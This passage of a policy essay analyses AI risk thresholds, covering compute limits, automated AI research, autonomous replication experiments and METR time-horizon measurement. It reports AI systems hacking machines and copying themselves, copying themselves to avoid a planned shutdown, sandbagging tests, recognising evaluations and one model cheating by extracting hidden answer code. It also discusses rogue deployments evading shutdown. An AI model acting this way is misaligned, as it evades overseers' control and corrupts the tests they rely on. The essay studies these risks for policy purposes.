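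Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to come with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the test might be whether an AI model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices was a step toward such a test, though it covered only part of the work. A model that passed a limit eval might still not be dangerous in practice, but no better test would be left to prove that. Karnofsky would then have the developer assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

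Limit evals are expensive, so he suggests using precursory capabilities differently, by designing cheaper tests of the skills a model would need to pass those evals. If a model lacks a necessary skill, it also lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer can stop testing. If it has the skill, the developer has learned very little, because a model can have the skill without having the dangerous capability.

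Tests that are quick to run reassure developers only while models keep failing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Precursors that companies demoted

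The EU's Code of Practice lists model capabilities that companies must consider when they look for sources of major risk. The list includes weapons and cyberattacks, but also operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, copying or improving oneself, automating AI research and using tools. Nearly every commercial agent does some of these things. The list can be broad because companies only have to analyse the capabilities on it.

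Companies have been more reluctant to attach safeguards to such general skills. In April 2025, OpenAI fully tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to set up and sustain copies of itself without human help) into a new group of research categories, which OpenAI thought could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It planned to keep developing tests and accounts of these threats, but did not tie particular safeguards to the test results.

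Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously and adapt. The second made this threshold a checkpoint that would prompt further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards.

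Google did much the same in April 2026. METR records that the previous version of Google's framework had critical capability levels, its main thresholds, for misalignment (the pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend). The new version instead has a lower, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This closely matches the middle of Pistillo and Stix's diagram. Google's response is also modest at first. It reassesses the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

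These decisions are understandable, because a company has little reason to pay for strict safeguards at a precursor that may never lead to harm. If its policy requires them, the company will be tempted to rewrite the policy. A precursor threshold is more likely to last if crossing it requires an inexpensive response.

### The case against banning an outcome

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by that outcome would take effect too late, since nobody would be left to enforce it.

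The lawyer points to areas of law that already penalise risky conditions before any damage occurs. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has broken in. An American exporter who supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever their intention. The AI Act is weaker in this respect because it prohibits companies from selling or using a banned system but not from building one. The lawyer fears that a ban modelled on the Act would end up like tax law, with companies paying advisers to keep them just within the wording and treating the occasional fine as a business expense.

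The point about timing is sound for a ban that refers to extinction or mass death, but not for every rule at the endpoint. An evaluator can find out that a model has a dangerous capability before anyone has used it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, so it applies long before an attack. A ban on a capability needs a test that people can run before anyone uses the capability.

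The essay calls for precise tests for capabilities such as autonomous replication, large-scale resource gathering and systematic deception. But precise tests are easier to game. A company that knows exactly which tasks count can train a model to fail them while leaving most of the underlying ability in place, or stop just short of the passing mark. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because a given amount of plutonium has a fixed weight. The lawyer raises this objection to limits on computing power, but it also applies to capability tests.

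In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss new risks and partly because they might be stricter than the danger required. Its policy instead called for an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold. Such a case is harder to game than a list of tasks, but someone has to judge it, and Anthropic concedes that parties may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which cases are adequate.

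The missile-control regime combines a numerical threshold with a catch-all rule for items that fall outside it. An AI law could likewise set a published test that most developers can use to plan, and let the regulator act on strong evidence that a model below the threshold is dangerous.

### Training compute as a substitute measure

If regulators can't agree on how to test a model's abilities, they can count the calculations used to train it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26.

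These rules use the amount of computation in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to determine who must test and report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the ban would apply to training runs that use more than about a twentieth as much computation. This would in effect create a safety margin, but it would also block many harmless and useful models.

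A compute limit has an advantage over any test of ability because it can apply before the model exists. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a regulator can estimate their size in advance and has something physical to inspect. An evaluator has to wait until the model is at least partly trained, and by then someone may be able to steal it.

But computing power is only loosely related to ability, and the relation keeps changing. Suppose researchers need a third as much computation each year to get the same result, a rate Anthropic uses in an illustration. After two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 today, and after four years one that takes 81 × 10^24, well above GPT-4's estimated total. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year. To keep its effect, governments would have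 to lower it repeatedly or restrict research into efficiency, and the 2025 proposal includes restrictions on research.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Efficiency might improve much faster if AI systems did the research themselves. A developer that automated its research could soon reach the other dangerous capabilities, so automated research is a precursor to nearly all of them. Karnofsky uses it as a stand-in for a range of risks from AI that can carry out research by itself.

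Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. For example, if more computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain per year, the total gain is a factor of 9 in a normal year and 81 in a year at double the rate.

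In the second case, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this wording in July 2026 to address the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, slows it down by as much. Progress would then look normal. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. The reasoning is fair if the worry is runaway acceleration. But it means a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without reaching the threshold, unless the models could also replace its staff outright. Anthropic admits that the threshold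 "has proven difficult to operationalize" and says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

A rule based on the rate of progress may also take effect too late, which was the lawyer's criticism. Google's first level applies when AI has already helped to accelerate progress substantially beyond historical rates. Its second applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google uses alert thresholds to give notice before either level is reached, and Anthropic's rule lets it act on an expected doubling, so neither company has to wait for the full effect. But both would be relying on forecasts, and faster AI progress could leave them less time to make those forecasts.

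### Do precursors come first?

All these early thresholds are useful only if the precursor appears long enough before the danger. Peter Barnett and colleagues, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2025 that it is unclear whether it does.

Part of the difficulty is that a model might acquire a dangerous capability and a skill that capability requires in the same training run, so the first test to detect one would also detect the other. Developers also test only at intervals. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because teams were rushing through frequent tests instead of improving them. If a precursor appeared just after one assessment and the dangerous capability four months later, the next assessment would find both. Anthropic's current policy reduces this problem by requiring a separate analysis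 when it releases a significantly more capable model.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's models reached High before Astra reached Critical, which is mildly encouraging, but the speed of progress is discouraging. After only a few days of new test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. In the simulated attack on a company network, models that sometimes finished came about two months after one that never did. Nobody has comparable evidence for scheming, where a capable system might conceal the skills that the zones depend on.

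Short notice matters most when a developer argues that its models are safe because of what they can't do. Anthropic's policy allows this argument at first for the risk that its models will carry out sabotage, and the company expects to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The argument is reasonable while the limits are real, but once a more capable model passes them, the developer loses its main reason for thinking the risk was low and needs safeguards that already work.

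## Restricting autonomous replication

Anthropic and OpenAI have both downgraded autonomous replication in their safety policies, and Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves it out of the thresholds for stronger safeguards. Many scientists still want governments to forbid it, because it could take away the simplest remedy for a misbehaving AI system, which today is for the operator to switch off the server. If the system could get other machines, install itself on them and keep them running, it would continue to run on those machines after the operator switched off the first.

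Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that once an AI system replicates autonomously, shutting down servers and monitoring requests to a company's model would stop working as safety measures. They also expect a kind of natural selection in which copies that avoid detection or earn money more efficiently would outlast the others, so the surviving population would become harder to remove even if nobody had designed it that way.

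### From Beijing to the call for red lines

In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and drew red lines for AI development. Their statement, as quoted by Today in the Markets, said that "no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit approval. The red lines also covered cyberattacks and deception, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the researchers compared the cooperation they wanted with Cold War efforts to avert nuclear war.

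The words "be able to" make this a ban on an ability, so a system could breach it without copying itself. A later scientists' statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, keeps that approach and puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in 2025. The Verge Today reports that more than 70 organisations signed it, along with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories asked governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project that began in January 2026 to build international consensus on such limits.

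*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups replication with resistance to shutdown and other "precursor capabilities" that researchers should track when they assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Beijing statement instead treats the ability to replicate as an endpoint. Which view is better depends on how close current systems are to replicating and how much harm would follow if they did.

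### What RepliBench and the Fudan study measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining computing resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. Its 2025 test, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks, which simplify what a system would have to do in the real world.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results, now out of date, for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing resources, and worst at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines that run them.

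Scores on separate tasks can overstate a system's ability to replicate. A system with a 60 percent chance of success at each of the four abilities would succeed at all four only about 13 percent of the time, if the chances are independent. AISI also notes that a real system would have to complete the actions in sequence and remain undetected, which RepliBench doesn't test.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested replication as a continuous process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked each of 32 AI systems to make a separate, running copy of itself that worked as the original did. They chose mainly models with downloadable weights, because a copy that relies on a company's server stops when the company switches the server off. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least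 once. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

Pan and colleagues concluded that these systems "already possess" the ability to self-replicate. This is true under their definition, which requires a copy on "a target device which it has access to". The systems had to log in to the device and install missing software, but they did not have to find a machine, pay for it or stop its owner from taking it back. Grey and Segerie place the remaining difficulties in those areas, citing identity checks, lasting deployments and realistic security. The study therefore shows that small models could set up a copy of themselves by early 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether a copy could survive outside a laboratory.

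### The 2026 results

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published a more demanding experiment in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into another computer and install a working AI agent there. Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they have no access to their own weights.

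| Model | Runs it refused | Working copy, among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
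| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 16 percent to 81 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end chip, did as well as GPT-5.4. Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers the rate for some models, including GPT-5.4, which falls to about 15 percent.

In a separate run, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy replicated to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland replicated to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the run while the last copy was still working.

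The larger Qwen model's results give some idea of how often such a chain would succeed. The model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. With one attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. But a copy that fails can try again. At 6 percent per attempt, 12 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

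Nobody monitored the targets in this experiment. The researchers had planted a single, easy security flaw in each one, and there were no further defences. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who likened such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports that the researchers stressed that the setting was controlled.

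METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides evidence on how well AI agents could resist people trying to stop them, from a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that the agents could start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone's approval or knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits were already less reassuring by December.

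### Which harms need replication

An AI system can help someone build a weapon, or sabotage important systems that a company has put it in charge of, without copying itself. Replication is closest to necessary for a system to keep operating on outside machines after its developer has tried to shut it down. Even then it might not be needed, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names deterring or preventing people from regaining control as another way to persist.

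The report says that losing control of AI would require a combination of abilities. It lists replication and six others, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and acting autonomously towards long-term goals. A system would have to use several of them in sequence, over long periods and in real-world conditions. It would also need a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and an environment that allowed it to. In February 2026 the report judged this combination beyond current systems. The Singapore document also considers current abilities insufficient, but describes early signs that highly autonomous systems are "an imminent concern".

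A rule restricting autonomous replication would make one kind of persistence less likely, which would help only in scenarios where the chain of steps leading to harm depends on it. It would not reduce the danger from a deceptive agent inside a company.

### Is copying the hardest step?

In 2024, METR named this scenario "rogue replication." According to Air and colleagues, METR's threat model treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Acquiring resources and evading shutdown go well beyond copying a file and starting a program, and they look harder to do.

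Air and colleagues' results fit that view, at least for the newest models. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64 percent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 percent, so most of the runs that gained control failed at the copying stage. Claude Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that difficulty. If copying was a rate-limiting step in 2025, it stopped being one for the leading models within about a year. The remaining obstacles are computers with security defenses and people who try to remove the copies.

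The central disagreement in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay from the French Center for AI Safety, is over how much people could do to stop AI systems that copy themselves. The essay argues that if a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI system can reliably earn more than that, the system can pay for its own copies, and their number could grow exponentially before levelling off. It accepts that people could probably stop early, clumsy versions. But it gives a 60 percent probability of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control once systems can also adapt, hide and resist shutdown, because a single surviving copy could start the spread again.

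A published reply argues that this is a weak threat model for AI of roughly human ability. Rogue systems would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power, and if they spent a lot of money, they would also have to deceive the police. Meanwhile, companies would be using millions of other AI systems for sensitive work, and those systems might also be untrustworthy. The reply adds that researchers introduced replication mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people later mistook it for the danger itself.

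Defenders don't have to catch every copy of an AI at once to reverse its spread. Suppose each copy sets up 1.2 others on average before someone removes it. A hundred copies would become about 250 after five rounds. If defenders removed copies a third sooner, each might set up only 0.8 others, and the hundred would shrink to about 33 over the same five rounds. The essay objects that the surviving copies would be the ones best at hiding, so the average might not stay at 0.8.

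The reply is more persuasive about the present. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that a rogue population could keep pace with the companies that build the most capable models. But the reply assumes that those companies keep advancing. If governments had agreed to slow AI development, rogue systems would not comply and would have less catching up to do. Governments strong enough to enforce a slowdown might also be able to keep most of the world's chips away from rogue systems, but probably not all of them.

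### Banning the ability

The Beijing wording would forbid anyone to build a system that can replicate. Its advantage is that a developer could find the ability in a test before any copy escaped. Such a rule would be weaker if models deliberately did badly in tests. AISI has found that models can do this when told to, but a search of more than 2,700 of its test transcripts found no model reasoning about doing so unprompted.

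A much bigger problem is that the skills replication needs are hard to separate from those needed for useful work. An agent that manages an online shop's computers might rent extra servers before a sale, install the shop's software on them, check that everything works and restart whatever fails. If that software includes the agent's own program, the agent has set up copies of itself while doing the job the shop gave it. Cloud administrators do this kind of work every day, and companies want agents that can take it over. An agent with none of the skills that replication needs would be nearly useless for the job.

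Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to replicate itself while keeping its other abilities. Pan and colleagues saw successful replication only in models above a certain score on a public test of general ability, and success was associated with better reasoning, language and instruction-following. A ban based on their replication test would have covered 11 of the 32 systems, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. People had already downloaded those models, so no regulator could have recalled them.

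A narrower ban might cover only systems that can replicate and survive a serious effort to remove them. By the standards that Evans and colleagues proposed for mirror life, this line would be more significant, because it marks the point where switching off servers stops working. But it would be less clear, because no responsible evaluator can release a system onto the internet to see whether anyone can remove it, so regulators would have to rely on simulations like those O'Reilly criticised.

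A developer could partly avoid this problem by leaving the skills in place and training the model to refuse when someone asks it to spread without permission. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Refusals protect models kept on a company's servers better than models people can download, because users can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, according to AISI.

### Banning the act

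A law could instead forbid people from letting an AI system copy itself onto machines without permission from those responsible for the machines. The shop's agent and the Palisade chain do technically similar things, but the agent would be legal because it has permission, while the chain would be illegal outside a laboratory.

A law against autonomous replication would add little against criminals, because breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries. This limits its value, since the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use agents to automate known attacks than about AI that acts on its own. The law would do more to change the behaviour of careless operators. It could require them to limit what their agents can reach, report any unauthorised copy promptly and help to remove it.

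Whether AI systems would replicate without a person's instruction is still disputed. AISI reports no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned of a plan to shut it down and copied itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. These scenarios gave the systems a reason and an opportunity to replicate, so they are better evidence that it can happen than of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Requiring operators to report replication attempts would help to resolve the dispute.

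A ban on autonomous replication itself takes effect only after the first breach, and people can learn from a breach only if they can undo it. METR's evidence from June suggests they still could, at least inside the companies. Such a ban is therefore reasonable for now, but it will become less adequate as systems get better at persisting.

### Checking who rents the machines

The closest counterpart to DNA synthesis screening is for companies that rent out computing power to verify each customer's identity before giving access to powerful machines, as banks do before opening an account. RepliBench includes tasks based on such checks, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists them among the steps that models could not reliably complete. The checks would therefore apply where AI systems have been weak and where a company already keeps records. Grey and Segerie warn that models could overcome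 this barrier within a few generations.

Computing providers can adopt only the customer check from DNA screening. They have no equivalent of the database of dangerous sequences, and an unauthorised AI agent at work can look much like an authorised one. To tell them apart, a provider might have to inspect its customers' data, which many businesses would not accept.

As with DNA synthesis, there are ways around an identity check. Some providers rent out powerful machines with little or no check, so a system turned away by one can try another. A human accomplice can also pass the check on its behalf. People who own chips, like people who own benchtop DNA synthesisers, don't have to ask a supplier each time they use them. A model that fits on a single chip needs so little computing power that a rule for large customers wouldn't cover it. The most capable models need far more hardware, so the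 check would be most useful against them.

An AI system that breaks into machines avoids the identity check for renting them. Suppose a system has a 0.5 chance of renting a machine and an independent 0.1 chance of breaking into one. An identity check that cuts the renting chance to 0.05 reduces its total chance of getting a machine from 0.55 to about 0.15, a drop of nearly three quarters. If the system's chance of breaking in were 0.5, the same check would reduce the total only from 0.75 to about 0.53. As AI gets better at hacking, identity checks will become less useful unless the owners of ordinary computers improve their security.

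The burden on legitimate customers would be much smaller than under a ban on the ability. Most would show their documents once, though people without recognised papers or an established company would have more trouble, as they do with DNA orders. The records would also help after a breach, because anyone trying to remove a rogue system has to find every machine it is running on, and the provider would know which customer to contact.

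## Restricting long-horizon agency

*Long-horizon agency* is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps over a long time with little supervision. An AI system would need it to keep copies of itself running on rented machines, for example, because it would have to spend weeks paying for the machines and staying ahead of the people removing the copies. Some researchers want to limit this ability because many of the outcomes they fear depend on it, so one restriction might guard against several dangers.

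The case for restricting long-horizon agency is strongest when the risk is loss of control. A system can't work against its developers for long without following a plan over time, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists acting autonomously towards long-term goals among the abilities an AI would need to escape human control.

Long-horizon agency is less necessary for deliberate misuse, because a person can pursue the goal over time. A criminal can make the plan, ask a chatbot for one piece at a time and put the pieces together. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the Singapore Consensus that people can break some harmful tasks into parts that each look harmless. Limiting agency would not prevent this kind of misuse, though the criminal would have to do more of the work.

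Long-horizon agency is also hard to isolate, because much of it is ordinary reliability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of such tasks. At 99.9 percent, it will finish about 90 percent. A developer who made this improvement only to reduce errors would also have built a much better long-horizon agent.

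### Proposals to limit agency

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues made the strictest well-known proposal, that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. These are systems that choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error using a score called a reward. If an agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over a long time, the people who can withhold the reward are an obstacle, and a capable enough agent would collect more by taking that power from them. Tests can't settle whether it would do so, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to seize control would itself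 be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore want controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

Later evidence supports the point about tests. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the test results were not reliable evidence of alignment. The point about reward is less certain for current products. Developers first train language models to predict text and only later use reinforcement learning, and according to the Singapore document, scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, these models have.

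Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, has proposed building a "Scientist AI", described in a 2025 paper, that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent: before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action broke any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block it if the probability was too high.

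This could preserve many benefits of AI in science, but it would need safeguards to stop users from turning the system into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries out that action and feeds back the result. The program and the system together would be an agent, even though the system itself only answers questions.

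Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would instead discourage systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he argues that this combination carries the most acute risks. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless, and in some cases personal criminal liability. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable enough. A self-driving car would be exempt because it is narrow, even though it is autonomous.

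Aguirre adds hard limits on computation as a backstop, starting at 10^27 FLOP for the total that goes into any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for the speed at which it runs. The first figure is a thousand times the training limit proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These caps don't address agency, so the proposal relies on the liability rule to restrict it. A legislature could enact that rule before anyone had agreed on detailed technical standards. But liability depends on a court being able to award damages afterwards, and Aguirre himself says it isn't the right tool for preventing large-scale harm and wants licensing to follow.

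The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and government bodies in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sets research priorities and doesn't recommend laws. Bengio and colleagues borrow Aguirre's three properties and describe a way to limit each. Developers can limit autonomy by *sandboxing*, which confines an agent to an environment where it can do little damage. They can limit generality by training a model to lose knowledge of a dangerous subject, and intelligence by using a weaker model where a weaker one will do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are not always reliable or competitive.

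### Measuring the length of a task

Any rule against "sufficiently capable" agents needs a way to measure them. The best-known candidate is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable timings.
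2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, usually with six separate runs at each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. This is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Here is an invented example with five tasks.

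| Time a person needs | Successes in six runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 82% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 18% |

This agent has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, meaning it should succeed at half of tasks that long. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 35 minutes. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the 80 percent horizon.

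The longest tasks have a lot of influence on the horizon. If the agent had succeeded in four of its six runs at the 8-hour task instead of one, those three extra successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours to about 5.6.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. It uses tasks that a computer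 can mark, and most office work is messier than that.

### The 2026 figures

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she calls her forecast much too conservative, though she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

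By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The problem became obvious in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested. In one case, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model extracted hidden code with information about the expected answer. R&D World gives the results under three ways of scoring such runs:

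- 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's standard rule
- 71 hours if METR discards them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. A law banning models with a horizon above 40 hours would have allowed or banned Sol depending on how the evaluator treated cheating.

On 20 November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing the news outlet The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that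 models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

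Evidence from inside the AI companies supports this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An agent that can finish a week of well-defined programming may therefore still need supervision every few hours on an ordinary project. Relying heavily on this gap for safety would be risky, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear test of success and are more like METR's tasks than office work.

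The trend is more reliable than any single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) similarly estimated that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction.

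A factor of 2.3 is tolerable for planning because, if horizons double every 3.6 months, it shifts the date when models reach a given level by a little over four months. It is much less tolerable in a statute, where it could determine whether a company may sell its main product.

A statute would also have to account for how much harder some increases in time horizon are than others of the same proportion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set warning levels at equal multiples could have plenty of time between some levels and very little between others.

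### Where a limit could attach

The earliest limit would be on training. Governments could forbid developers from rewarding a model for pursuing goals over long periods. Cohen and colleagues proposed something close to this. But reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, so a ban would restrict the methods behind the most popular products. Compliance would also be hard to verify from outside, because a data centre looks much the same whatever it is training. Keep the Future Human suggests chips that produce cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a training run. Even if compliance could be verified, a model trained only on short tasks could become good at long ones by making fewer mistakes.

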